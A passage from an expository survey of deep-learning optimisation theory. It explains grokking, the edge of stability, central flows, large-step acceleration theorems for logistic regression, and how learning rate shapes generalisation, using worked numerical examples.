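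In the limit of small initialisation, the ℓ1 norm describes the solution gradient descent chooses at every depth, whereas the effect of an explicit penalty on the weights depends on depth. Kamber and Parhi (2026) explain in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* that weight decay on a product of L matrices is equivalent to penalising the product's singular values raised to the power 2/L. For L = 2 this is the nuclear norm, but for deeper products it favours low rank more strongly. So we cannot work out the implicit bias of gradient descent by assuming that it acts like a penalty on large weights.

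Woodworth and colleagues found the same transition in real networks. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 5,000 ReLU units on MNIST, choosing the best learning rate for each size of starting weights. Every network reached 100 per cent training accuracy and a training loss below 10⁻⁵, but test error was about 1.4 per cent when the starting weights were up to twice the standard size and about 2.4 per cent when they were 50 times the standard size or more. A network whose hidden layer was frozen at its random starting weights had an error of 2.7 per cent, so the features learned from the large start were hardly better than random ones.

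The standard size for the starting weights was close to the point where the networks would have entered the lazy regime. Woodworth and colleagues suggest this is because engineers have tuned the standard for both easy training and good results. Width also affects the transition. When they filled in 10 × 10 matrices of rank 1 from 60 known entries, the model recovered the matrix if the variance of the starting weights multiplied by the width was well below 1. When this product was well above 1, the missing entries hardly changed from their starting values.

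In classification, the starting size matters less if training goes on for long enough. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) reconciles the lazy regime with the maximum-margin results, which do not depend on the starting point. Even from a very large start, a classifier eventually reaches the rich bias if training continues indefinitely. A run can therefore stay at a lazy solution for a long time, leaving it only once the training loss is very small.

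### Grokking

Researchers have observed a delayed change of this kind, called grokking, in networks. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI named it in January 2022, after training small transformers on tables of arithmetic. In their best-known example, a network was trained on half of the divisions modulo 97 (division in arithmetic that wraps around after 96) and tested on the other half. It fitted the training half almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed poor until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become almost perfect.

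The two-feature model above produces a slow version of this if we add weight decay. Let weight decay shrink every weight at a rate λ. The gradient of the loss pushes pᵢ and qᵢ by equal proportions in opposite directions, so it has no effect on their product. Only weight decay changes the product, which gives

pᵢqᵢ = (αe^(−λt))²

After time t, the model is therefore at the fit it would have reached from a starting size of αe^(−λt), apart from a small error on the training example. With α = 1 and λ = 0.001, it fits the example by t = 0.11 with coefficients (0.400, 0.199), then reaches (0.467, 0.067) at about t = 2,300 and (0.496, 0.007) at about t = 4,600. A run from α = 0.01 reaches (0.496, 0.007) at t = 1.64. If the true label depends only on the first feature, the run from α = 1 fits the training data about 15 times sooner but takes nearly 3,000 times as long to generalise.

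In this model the predictions improve gradually. A classifier's accuracy can jump even when its outputs change gradually, because accuracy changes only when the correct answer's score overtakes the others.

Several studies support the view that grokking in networks is also a move from the lazy to the rich regime. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2023 and produced grokking in a two-layer network on a regression task without weight decay, so weight decay cannot be the only cause. In the same year, Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues proved that large starting weights with slight weight decay can hold a network at a lazy solution for a long time before it switches abruptly to one with a small norm or a large margin. In 2024, Mohamad Amin Mohamadi and colleagues proved that, on modular addition, a standard network in the lazy regime cannot generalise unless it sees a constant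 fraction of all possible sums, while a network in the rich regime can generalise from far fewer.

In 2025 Branton DeMoss and colleagues estimated the complexity of networks during training by how far they could compress the weights without losing performance. Complexity rose while the networks memorised the training examples and fell when they began to generalise. In networks trained without regularisation, it stayed high. That seems to conflict with the regression result of Kumar and colleagues, but the two studies used different tasks, and networks trained without regularisation can leave the lazy regime so slowly that the experiment ends first.

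Grokking shows that it can be misleading to judge a network when it first fits its training data. The network trained on division would have looked like a failure at that point, and its training loss gave little sign that it would later generalise. But the long delay is not what makes the final solution good. Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark induced grokking on images by starting with unusually large weights, and nearly eliminated it on arithmetic by keeping the weights small. The arithmetic networks then generalised at about the same time as they fitted the training data.

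## How do large learning rates speed up training?

The exact results in the previous section assume a learning rate small enough for training to follow gradient flow. Engineers use much larger rates because small ones take too many steps. Above a certain rate, training leaves the gradient-flow path and the loss no longer falls steadily. In practice, training still reaches a low loss, and does so sooner than it would at a small rate, although classical optimisation theory predicts that it should diverge.

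### The limit on a quadratic

In the two-weight valley of the first section, gradient descent was stable only at learning rates below 2 divided by the larger curvature. For a single weight x with loss ½Sx², whose curvature is S everywhere, each step likewise multiplies x by (1 − ηS), so x shrinks only if

S < 2/η

Above that limit, x changes sign at every step and grows.

Near any setting of the weights, a quadratic with the same Hessian approximates the network's loss. The sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of that Hessian. By this reasoning, gradient descent with learning rate η should be stable only where the sharpness is below 2/η.

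### The edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness of real networks during full-batch training. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of 200 units, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At a very small learning rate, its sharpness rose almost throughout training, a pattern they call progressive sharpening.

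At η = 0.01 the sharpness reached 2/η = 200, and the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, as on the quadratic. The oscillation was at first too small to affect the loss, which spiked about 215 steps later. The loss then came down again instead of diverging, and it kept falling over the long run, with many short rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues found this regime, called the edge of stability, in fully connected and convolutional networks and in a transformer trained on text.

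To check that the learning rate was holding the sharpness down, they lowered it from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only when training was back at the edge of stability.

Gradient descent can stay below the edge of stability, but training is then slow. Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network with batch normalisation on all of CIFAR-10, using a close numerical approximation to gradient flow. Sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so a learning rate that is stable throughout must be below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009. Training to 99 per cent accuracy took 14.91 units of time (the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps), so a stable learning rate would require at least 16,622 steps. At η = 0.16, the network needed 329 steps, about 50 times fewer.

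The faster run used a learning rate about 178 times the largest stable one and lasted 52.6 units of time, three and a half times as long as gradient flow. Training at the edge of stability therefore made slower progress per unit of time, but each step covered so much more time that the run needed far fewer steps.

The advantage is smaller in other cases. With cross-entropy loss, the two-layer network needed 1,000 steps at a large rate and 3,700 at a stable one. Progressive sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, so training in these cases is less likely to reach the edge of stability at a given learning rate.

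Cohen and colleagues also tried resetting the learning rate at every step to 1 divided by the current sharpness, a textbook recommendation that makes the loss fall each time. Training was much slower than with a constant rate of 1 divided by the initial sharpness, even though the constant rate often made the loss rise. A steadily falling loss is therefore a poor sign of fast training.

### Self-stabilisation

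The quadratic approximation treats the curvature as constant, so it cannot explain why the oscillation stops growing. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) adds the cubic term, which describes how the curvature changes.

Let u be the sharpest direction and w̄ a point where the sharpness is S. If the weights have moved a distance x along u, the displacement adds about ½x²S to the loss. S itself depends on where w̄ is, so this extra loss has a slope too, and the gradient becomes

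∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄)

The term xSu causes the oscillation, but it changes sign whenever x does, so its effects nearly cancel over two steps. The term ½x²∇S has the same sign on both sides of the valley. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this term always pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, and the push grows with the square of the oscillation's size.

Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Damian and colleagues reduce the process to two equations:

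x ← −(1 + ηy)x

y ← y + η(α − βx²/2)

Here α = −∇L·∇S measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖². While x is small, the sharpness rises steadily. Once it passes 2/η, y is positive and x grows at every step. When |x| exceeds √(2α/β), the downward push is stronger than the upward one and the sharpness falls. After it drops below 2/η, x shrinks again and the cycle can restart.

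Gradient descent on the loss L(x, s) = ½sx² − s goes through a full cycle. The curvature along x is s, and the slope in s is ½x² − 1, so α and β are both 1. The learning rate is η = 0.1, which makes the limit 20, and training starts at x = 0.1 and s = 20.

| Step | Size of x | Curvature s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 21.0 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 21.9 |
| 25 | 1.52 | 22.2 |
| 30 | 3.88 | 21.3 |
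| 32 | 4.64 | 19.8 |
| 39 | 0.66 | 16.7 |

The curvature starts to fall at step 25, when |x| passes √2, and drops below the limit at step 32. By then the loss has risen from −19.9 to about 193, and it falls again as x shrinks. This example has only two weights, x and s, but a network has many other directions in which the loss can keep falling while the oscillation grows and shrinks.

Damian and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, gradient descent stays close to the path that reduces the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. They assume that descent would otherwise keep raising the sharpness and that only one eigenvalue of the Hessian is near 2/η, but in networks several eigenvalues often reach it together.

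Their analysis starts at the edge, so it leaves open why training gets there. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, approaches this through an exact formula for the change in loss at step k:

L(w_{k+1}) − L(w_k) = −½‖d_k‖² (2/η − r_k)

where d_k is the step and r_k a weighted average of the curvature along it. The loss falls when r_k is below 2/η and rises when it is above. Adding up all the steps gives the total fall in loss, which is finite. If the sum of the squared step lengths keeps growing, the average of r_k, weighted by those squared lengths, must therefore approach 2/η.

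That condition matters because in a run that follows gradient flow closely, the sum of the squared steps is only about η times the fall in loss, so the formula places no useful constraint on the curvature. Litman's result therefore doesn't explain progressive sharpening in slow runs. It also doesn't predict how fast the loss falls at the edge of stability.

### Central flows

To study speed, it helps to ignore the individual oscillations. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, averaged them out. Over a few steps x averages to zero and x² to some value σ², so the averaged weights follow

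dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Since the sharpness is constant on average at the edge, the two effects on it must cancel, which fixes σ² at 2α/β. The resulting smooth path, called a central flow, follows the gradient after removing the part that would raise the sharpness above 2/η. Below the edge, it is the same as gradient flow.

They tested the flow on six network designs, including convolutional networks and transformers, by computing it alongside the real optimiser. The two stayed close, while gradient flow drifted away from the optimiser after training reached the edge of stability. The argument for the flow is informal and covers only full-batch training without momentum. The flow is also less accurate at very large learning rates, with cross-entropy loss and for networks with ReLU units.

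The central flow splits the uneven loss curve into the loss along a smooth path and the extra loss from bouncing between the walls of the valley. With one oscillating direction, this extra loss averages σ²/η. The loss along the smooth path never rises, so training makes steady progress even when the measured loss goes up.

The learning rate sets how much time each step covers and limits this path to regions where the sharpness is at most 2/η. The limit changes which solution training reaches, which may affect test error, but it does not speed up plain gradient descent. Cohen and colleagues prove that, at any point on the path, the loss falls no faster than it would under gradient flow from the same point. The VGG figures fit this, since the run at the edge needed more time but far fewer steps. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, larger learning rates usually trained faster, so the longer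 steps more than made up for the limit.

### Adaptive optimisers

For adaptive optimisers, low curvature does contribute to speed. RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, divides each weight's learning rate by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Cohen and colleagues began with a simpler version, Scalar RMSProp, which uses a single step size, η/√ν, for the whole network. Here η is the learning rate and ν is a running average of the squared length of the gradient.

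When the steps are too long, the weights oscillate and the gradients grow, which raises ν and shortens the steps. At the edge of stability, this feedback keeps the actual step size at about 2/S, the largest stable value for the current sharpness. The chosen learning rate η no longer sets this step size directly, but it controls the strength of the push towards lower sharpness.

A higher η therefore tends to slow training at first, because more of each step goes into reducing sharpness. Later it speeds training up, because steps can be twice as long in a region with half the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues call this "acceleration via regularization".

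They tested the explanation by removing the push towards lower sharpness from the equations while still setting the step size to 2/S. The altered flow was faster at first but slower over the long run, because it entered sharper regions and had to take shorter steps. Full RMSProp gave the same result, though they found this result harder to support with theory because each weight has its own step size. The experiments used small networks and full batches, so they support the mechanism but don't show how much it contributes to Adam's speed in large-scale training.

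### Acceleration theorems for logistic regression

The evidence that large learning rates speed up training in neural networks is mostly experimental. For logistic regression on linearly separable data, mathematicians have proved that an unstable start makes training faster. *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) analyses full-batch gradient descent with a constant learning rate of any size. It scales the inputs to length at most 1 and assumes that some direction separates the classes with margin γ.

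The curvature of this loss depends on how well the model fits the data. If every example has a large positive score, small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. The sharpness is never greater than the loss, so once the loss is below 1/η, the sharpness is below 2/η and the loss falls steadily from then on. Wu and colleagues proved that training reaches this point within a number of steps proportional to η, as long as η is at least comparable to the number of examples. After t further steps, the loss is of order 1/(ηt), ignoring factors of γ and logarithms.

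A larger η therefore lengthens the unstable phase but speeds up the stable one. Given a budget of T steps, they set η proportional to T, so that the unstable phase takes at most half the budget. The remaining steps bring the loss down to order 1/T². For a data set with two examples, they proved that if the loss never rises, it cannot fall faster than order 1/t.

A similar pair of examples shows how instability helps. Let the inputs be (0.1, 0.995) and (0.1, −0.497), both in the positive class. They share the same small first feature, but their second features have opposite signs. Gradient descent starts at zero with η = 1,000, and its first step overshoots along the second feature and misclassifies the second example. Each later step adds 500 times whichever example is misclassified to the weights, so the second weight jumps between about 124, −124 and 373. The loss climbs from 0.69 to 85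 at step 3. The first weight grows by 50 at every step, and after 13 steps it is large enough for the model to classify both examples correctly. One step later the loss is about 0.0001. The loss falls at every step only if η is at most about 17, and reaching 0.0001 then takes roughly 60,000 steps.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression*, point out that the 2024 result gives a gain only for target losses below about 1 divided by the number of examples. Its best learning rate η also depends on the number of steps, so changing that number means restarting training. They instead divide the learning rate by the current loss, which compensates for the flattening of the loss surface. After 1/γ² steps, the average of the weights along the run has a loss of at most e^(−γ²η/4), and η can be arbitrarily large.

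The table compares the methods for γ = 0.1 and a target loss of ε = 10⁻⁶, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the theorems.

| Learning rate | Order of steps needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Small, constant | 1/(γ²ε) | 100,000,000 |
| Large, constant | 1/(γ²√ε) | 100,000 |
| Small, divided by the loss | ln(1/ε)/γ² | 1,400 |
| Large, divided by the loss | 1/γ² | 100 |

Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, any method that uses only full-batch gradients needs on the order of 1/γ² steps to classify every example correctly. The perceptron, an early machine learning algorithm, matches this bound by adding one misclassified example to its weights at a time, much as gradient descent does in the two-example case.

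Once a linear classifier has separated the classes, it can keep lowering its loss just by enlarging its weights. The number of steps needed to separate the classes is therefore a more meaningful measure of speed than the tiny final losses, and the theorem on large constant rates offers no gain on that measure.

Adding a penalty on large weights gives the loss a single finite minimum. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Marion and Bartlett, 2025) studies a penalty of strength λ, which makes the condition number κ of order 1/λ. The number of steps grows in proportion to κ with small learning rates, but only as √κ with a learning rate η of order 1/√λ. This is the same rate as Nesterov momentum, a classical acceleration method. For λ = 10⁻⁶, it means about a thousand steps instead of a million, ignoring constants and the dependence on the target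 loss.

This holds when the penalty λ is very small, at most about 1/n² for n examples. For larger penalties, the step count grows as κ^(2/3). Under further assumptions about the data, training diverges from almost every starting point if the learning rate η is much above 1/(λ ln(1/λ)).

Instability cannot speed up training on a quadratic, because the curvature is the same everywhere and a learning rate above 2/S always diverges. In logistic regression, the surface flattens as the fit improves, so a rate that is too large at the start becomes stable later. In neural networks, gradient descent tends to make the surface sharper, and oscillation pushes the curvature back down. The theorems prove that instability can speed up training in logistic regression, but Wu, Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems do not explain progressive sharpening.

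### Where the edge lies

Most training uses momentum and mini-batches, and both shift the edge of stability. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared ten optimisers that combine past gradients in different ways. Each network was trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 4,096 images for 200,000 steps, at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ up to values where training broke down.

With standard heavy-ball momentum, each gradient also contributes to later weight updates. At the common setting β = 0.9, its total contribution is ten times what it would be under plain gradient descent, so the effective learning rate is 10η. When Lee and Lee compared runs at equal effective learning rates, the loss and sharpness curves of all ten optimisers almost coincided until they reached the edge of stability.

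They found three ranges of learning rate:

- At low rates the sharpness drifted down from its starting value and the loss barely changed.
- At middle rates the sharpness rose and the loss fell much faster.
- At high rates the sharpness settled at a value inversely proportional to the learning rate.

Progressive sharpening is not universal, even in ordinary networks. If the learning rate is so high that the edge lies below the initial sharpness, the sharpness falls to the edge instead of rising to it. The network and its data determine the path to the edge, and the optimiser determines where the edge is.

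Cohen and colleagues (2021) found that in full-batch training with heavy-ball momentum, the sharpness levels off at 2(1 + β)/η, which is 3.8/η for β = 0.9. Plain gradient descent at the same effective learning rate, 10η, would have a stability limit of 0.2/η. Momentum therefore allows steps of the same effective length on a surface 19 times as sharp, which is a large part of why it speeds up training.

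Small batches remove the higher sharpness limit that momentum allows in full-batch training. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) explains that in mini-batch training, batch sharpness settles at 2/η. Batch sharpness is the average curvature of each mini-batch's loss along that mini-batch's gradient. The sharpness of the full training loss stays lower. In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) found that with momentum, batch sharpness levelled off at 2(1 + β)/η for large batches, as in full-batch training, but at 2(1 − β)/η for small ones. For β = 0.9 and η = 0.01, those values are 380 and 20. The lower value equals the stability limit for plain SGD at the same effective learning rate. They attribute the drop to momentum amplifying the random differences between mini-batches.

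## Do large learning rates lead to solutions that generalise better?

A large learning rate η shortens training. It also keeps full-batch gradient descent from settling at solutions that fit the training data perfectly but whose sharpness exceeds the stability limit of 2/η. Whether the remaining solutions generalise better depends on the network and the data.

The belief that large learning rates improve generalisation is older than the theory. Engineers often start with a large learning rate and lower it later, because this tends to give better test accuracy than a small rate throughout. *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (2019) reports that a network trained with a small rate fits the data sooner and has lower test error early on, but the network that started with a large rate reaches a lower test error soon after its rate is reduced.

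The proposed explanation is that the learning rate affects the order in which a network learns patterns. Suppose some training examples contain a weak linear signal, others contain a point z from one class that lies between two points, z − ζ and z + ζ, from the other class, and many contain both patterns. No linear rule can separate the points around z. At a small rate, the network soon memorises these points. Examples that it already fits produce almost no gradient, so it learns the linear signal from only the few that remain. At a large rate, the noise in training keeps the network from fitting the points around z, so it first learns the linear signal from the whole training set. In a test on CIFAR-10 images with a small added patch, a network trained at a small rate memorised the patch immediately and did worse on unmodified images than one trained at a large rate, which did not learn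 the patch until the rate dropped.

That account relies on noise, but large rates also change the solution in full-batch training, which has none.

### Fitting a curve through noisy points

The simplest demonstration comes from a conference tutorial, *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (Wu, Wang and Fazel, 2025). They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units on 30 points with noisy labels, using full-batch gradient descent on the squared error and no explicit regularisation. With a single input, the network's output is a line made of straight pieces, and each unit can add one kink, so 1,000 units are more than enough to fit every point, including the noise. They tried learning rates of 0.01, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and larger rates gave fitted lines with fewer straight pieces.

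Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, proved that this is no accident. Let cₖ be the change of slope that unit k makes at its kink tₖ. If gradient descent settles at a perfect fit, then

Σₖ |cₖ| g(tₖ) ≤ 1/η − 1/2

For imperfect fits, the right-hand side has a further term that grows with the noise in the labels and the network's error. The weight g(t) depends on where the training inputs lie, and is the smaller of two values, one for the inputs on each side of t. The value for the inputs to the right of t is p² × d × √(1 + m²), where p is their share of all inputs, d is their average distance from t and m is their average value. The value for the left side is defined in the same way.

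The proof is short when the network fits the training data perfectly. The Hessian is then the average over training examples of ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ, where ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the prediction on example i with respect to the network's parameters. The sharpness, which is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, is at least the squared length of the average gradient. The output bias contributes 1 to that squared length, and each hidden unit contributes at least 2|cₖ|g(tₖ). The sharpness is therefore at least 1 + 2Σ|cₖ|g(tₖ), and since it can't exceed 2/η, the inequality follows.

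The limit on the weighted sum is 1.5 at η = 0.5 and 99.5 at η = 0.01. Suppose 30 inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the labels alternate between 0.5 above and 0.5 below a straight line. A perfect fit has to zigzag with slopes of about ±14.5, so its slope changes by about 29 at each of the 28 inner points. The weighted sum of these changes is about 30, so gradient descent can settle on this zigzag at a learning rate of 0.01 but not at any rate above about 0.03. Halving the spacing between inputs doubles the slopes and the number of kinks, so the sum grows as n² and the largest learning rate that allows memorisation shrinks as 1/n².

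The protection weakens towards the edges of the data. In this example g is 0.14 in the middle and 0.00017 at 0.9, so a kink at 0.9 counts about 800 times less than one in the middle. For that reason, the generalisation guarantee covers only the interior of the data, where the generalisation gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5). If the learning rate is well chosen and the training error is below the noise level, the squared distance from the true curve shrinks as n^(−4/5), whereas no kernel method can beat n^(−3/4) on the same class of curves. This advantage over the lazy regime is modest, a factor of about 1.6 at 10,000 examples, ignoring constants.

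A learning rate can also be too large, because it limits the kinks of the true curve as well as those that fit noise. In the tutorial by Wu and colleagues, test error fell and then rose as the learning rate increased. For the logistic loss, which the tutorial also covers, low sharpness alone does not guarantee generalisation even with one input variable, because an overfitted network can become flat just by enlarging its weights.

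### Inputs with many features

The guarantee can fail completely when inputs have thousands of features, as images do. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, constructed a flat network that memorises all its training data. Suppose the n training inputs are distinct points on a sphere of radius 1. A plane can separate any one of them from the rest, so a network with n hidden units can have a separate unit for each example, active only on that example. Each unit then affects only one of the n terms in the loss. If its output weight is ±1, it contributes (y² + 2)/n to the curvature, where y is the example's label. Units active on different examples do not interact, so the sharpness of the whole network is at most (D² + 2)/n, where D is the largest absolute value of any label. If the output includes a constant, the bound increases by 1. With the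 constant, 1,000 examples and labels between −1 and 1, the sharpness is at most 1.003, so the memorising network is stable at learning rates up to about 1.99, whatever the labels are within that range.

With one input, this trick works only for the two end points, because any other kink has data on both sides. Liang and colleagues measure the difference by a point's depth, which is the smallest share of the data that any plane through the point leaves on one side. If the boundary of a hidden unit passes through a point of depth 0.2, the unit is active on at least a fifth of the data, and the stability limit restrains it. Near the outside of the data, depth is close to zero, and the limit barely restrains units from fitting noise. The bound on the generalisation gap therefore has one term for the share of data in the shallow region and another for the networks possible in the deep region.

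In high dimensions, most of the volume of a ball lies near its surface. For inputs spread evenly through a 50-dimensional ball, Liang and colleagues proved that the worst generalisation gap among networks that meet a weighted limit of this kind shrinks no faster than n^(−2/51). Halving that gap could take 47 million times as much data. Real data tend to have more structure. If the inputs lie on a mixture of flat m-dimensional pieces, the gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2m+4)), and this exponent does not depend on the number of input features. For a mixture of lines, halving the bound takes 64 times as much data.

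The theorems cover every network with sharpness of at most 2/η, whether or not training would find it, so Liang and colleagues also tested gradient descent. They trained networks on 50-dimensional inputs with noisy labels and compared the predictions on those inputs with the true function. A network that memorised the noise would have an error close to 1, the noise variance. The error was 1.02 for inputs on a sphere and 0.07 for inputs on a union of 20 lines. Most units trained on the sphere were active on less than 10 per cent of the data, as in the memorising construction, while many of those trained on the lines were active on 10 to 40 per cent.

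They also compared 30,000 MNIST images with an equal number of Gaussian noise inputs, labelled by the same underlying rule. Gradient descent soon fitted the noise inputs perfectly, but it took tens of thousands of steps to begin overfitting the images, and then did so only mildly. Here fast training is a warning sign, because the data that are easiest to separate are also the easiest to memorise. This may also be why Zhang and colleagues found random images quicker to fit than photographs. Liang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation may speed up training in the same way, by making the signals inside a network easier to separate, but they have not tested this.

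### Small weights against low sharpness

The theorems above compare flat solutions with sharp ones. In practice, a higher learning rate also changes the size of the weights, and Matveev and colleagues measured both effects. Their basic network had two hidden layers of 200 units and trained on the first 5,000 images of MNIST or CIFAR-10. For each setting they fixed the starting weights, tried at least 20 learning rates and ran full-batch gradient descent until the training loss fell below a set threshold. They also computed the gradient-flow path and recorded the highest sharpness along it, s_GF. The learning rates then fell into two ranges, separated by a critical rate

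η_c = 2/s_GF

Below the critical rate η_c, the final sharpness and weight norm barely changed with the learning rate and matched those of gradient flow. Above it, the sharpness fell in proportion to 1/η and the norm rose, in some cases after a brief dip. The pattern held for convolutional networks, a ResNet and a vision transformer, for two activation functions and for several definitions of the norm. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness reached 2/η during training but dropped below it by the end. Training to a lower loss raised s_GF and so lowered η_c. This rate can be far below those that make training fast, as it would be for the VGG network in the previous section.

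Learning rates below η_c, which give the smallest norm, never had the lowest test loss. In some settings the test loss kept falling as the rate rose. In others it was U-shaped, clearly on MNIST with squared error and more weakly on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy. CIFAR-10 with squared error showed no U-shape. The number of steps to reach the threshold fell roughly as 1/η below η_c, and more slowly above it. Raising the rate from a very small value therefore tends to improve both training speed and test loss, but in the U-shaped cases a further increase can speed up training while raising the test loss.

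Matveev and colleagues explain the U-shape with a model that has one weight per feature, which a single training example can illustrate. Let x = (2, 1) with label 2, and let the prediction be β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where βᵢ = wᵢ². The perfect fits satisfy 2β₁ + β₂ = 2, and each has squared norm β₁ + β₂ and sharpness 4(4β₁ + β₂). The fit with the smallest norm is (β₁, β₂) = (1, 0), with sharpness 16. The flattest is (0, 2), with sharpness 8 and twice the squared norm. Along the perfect fits from the first to the second, sharpness falls steadily as the norm rises.

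Training from small, equal weights moves towards (1, 0), because w₁ grows faster than w₂. If η is above 2/16 = 0.125, that fit is unstable and w₁ oscillates around it. Let r be the prediction minus the label. Each step multiplies w₁ by (1 − 4ηr) and w₂ by (1 − 2ηr). Suppose the oscillation doubles w₁ in one step and halves it in the next. The multipliers for w₂ are then 1.5 and 0.75, so w₂ grows by 12.5 per cent every two steps while w₁ returns to its starting value. This shifts the fit towards the second feature until the sharpness is low enough for the oscillation to die out.

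The values in the table hold if training settles where the sharpness equals 2/η. The last three columns give the mean squared error on new inputs for three possible true rules, all of which agree with the training example. The features of the new inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Learning rate | Sharpness | Solution (β₁, β₂) | Error if the rule is (1, 0) | Error if the rule is (0.67, 0.67) | Error if the rule is (0, 2) |
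|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 or less | 16 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.56 | 5 |
| 0.15 | 13.3 | (0.67, 0.67) | 0.56 | 0 | 2.22 |
| 0.2 | 10 | (0.25, 1.5) | 2.81 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 8 | (0, 2) | 5 | 2.22 | 0 |

If only the first feature matters, every increase in the learning rate above 0.125 raises the error. If only the second matters, every increase lowers it, and if both matter equally, the error is U-shaped.

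Matveev and colleagues analysed data in which all features matter equally. The flattest fit had a higher error than the one with the smallest norm, and the best fit lay between the two. In their simulations, training diverged at many learning rates for which a stable perfect fit still existed, so every run that converged above η_c had a lower error than the smallest-norm fit. They suggest this is why the right-hand side of the U is often missing in real networks. In a similarly simple classification example, the flattest classifier instead did better than the one with the largest margin.

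### Longer inputs

The recurrent network of Kamber and Parhi, in which larger learning rates led to worse predictions on long sequences, is a clearer case of harm. It updates a memory h as it reads each item y:

h ← W₁h + W₂y

The network's prediction is W₃h. An item read j steps earlier affects it through the product W₃W₁ʲW₂. Training on sequences of a fixed length determines these products only up to that length. Beyond it, an item's influence follows the powers of W₁, whose growth depends on the spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of W₁. After 100 steps, the influence shrinks to 0.6 per cent with a radius of 0.95 and grows 130-fold with a radius of 1.05. Kamber and Parhi show that when the memory is large enough, perfect fits exist with any choice of eigenvalues.

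The harm appeared at learning rates high enough to reach the edge of stability. Among those runs, higher rates led to a larger spectral radius (counting only the parts of W₁ that affect the output) and even worse predictions. They derived an exact formula for the sharpness of every perfect fit, but the link between flatness and the radius is still a hypothesis. They suspect that the flattest fits with a large radius are at least as flat as the flattest fits with a small radius, which would mean that a tighter stability limit can exclude only small radii.

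Their motivation was Mamba, a family of recurrent language models whose predictions get much worse on texts longer than those they trained on. The experiments do not show that the learning rate causes this problem in Mamba. Anil and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger learning rates improved transformers' performance on longer inputs, which is the opposite effect. A transformer does not pass its memory through the same matrix at every item, so there is no obvious reason to expect the same mechanism there.

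### Which training examples benefit

All the results so far treat the solution as a whole. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, asked which examples a network learns faster at the edge. They trained a network to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and tracked four groups of 50:

- typical images, close to the average of their class
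- images near the boundary between the classes
- outliers with correct labels, which they made by pushing images far away from the other class
- typical images with the wrong label

When the sharpness first reached 2/η, Kwag and colleagues split the run into two copies. One kept its learning rate and stayed at the edge of stability. They halved the learning rate of the other, which raised its limit to 4/η and took it off the edge for a while. They compared the copies at equal values of learning rate times steps, so that neither had covered more training time. The copy at the edge learned the outliers and mislabelled images faster, while the other learned the typical and boundary images faster.

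The reason is that the oscillation pushes the network towards lower sharpness, which reduces a group's loss only if lowering the sharpness and fitting the group require similar weight changes. The outliers had all been moved in the same direction, and their combined gradient lined up almost perfectly with the sharpest direction. When Kwag and colleagues instead moved each outlier the same distance in a random direction, the outliers' influence on the sharpest direction fell about tenfold and the advantage largely disappeared. A group must also keep producing gradients to benefit. Under cross-entropy loss, the outliers' gradients faded once the network classified them confidently, and only the mislabelled images still gained from the edge.

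Learning mislabelled images faster is unlikely to improve generalisation. This result is compatible with the curve-fitting result, in which large rates prevented the network from fitting noise, because that theorem limits where training can settle, while this experiment measures the order of learning during training. With thousands of input features, the limit may also be too weak to keep the network from fitting a few wrong labels. Kwag and colleagues have preliminary evidence that staying at the edge can improve robustness to small changes in the images, or accuracy on unusual images, depending on where the outliers lie. The trade-off between groups also appeared in other networks and pairs of classes, but it weakened as the number of classes grew.

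### Training that does not settle

A run at the edge of stability may never converge to a single point, in which case the sharpness of a final solution is not well defined. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) treats training as a random dynamical system and studies its attractor, the set of weights that the system settles into and keeps moving within. Two runs on this set can move apart exponentially even though neither diverges, which is a problem for the stability argument of Hardt and colleagues because it bounds the generalisation gap by how close two runs stay.

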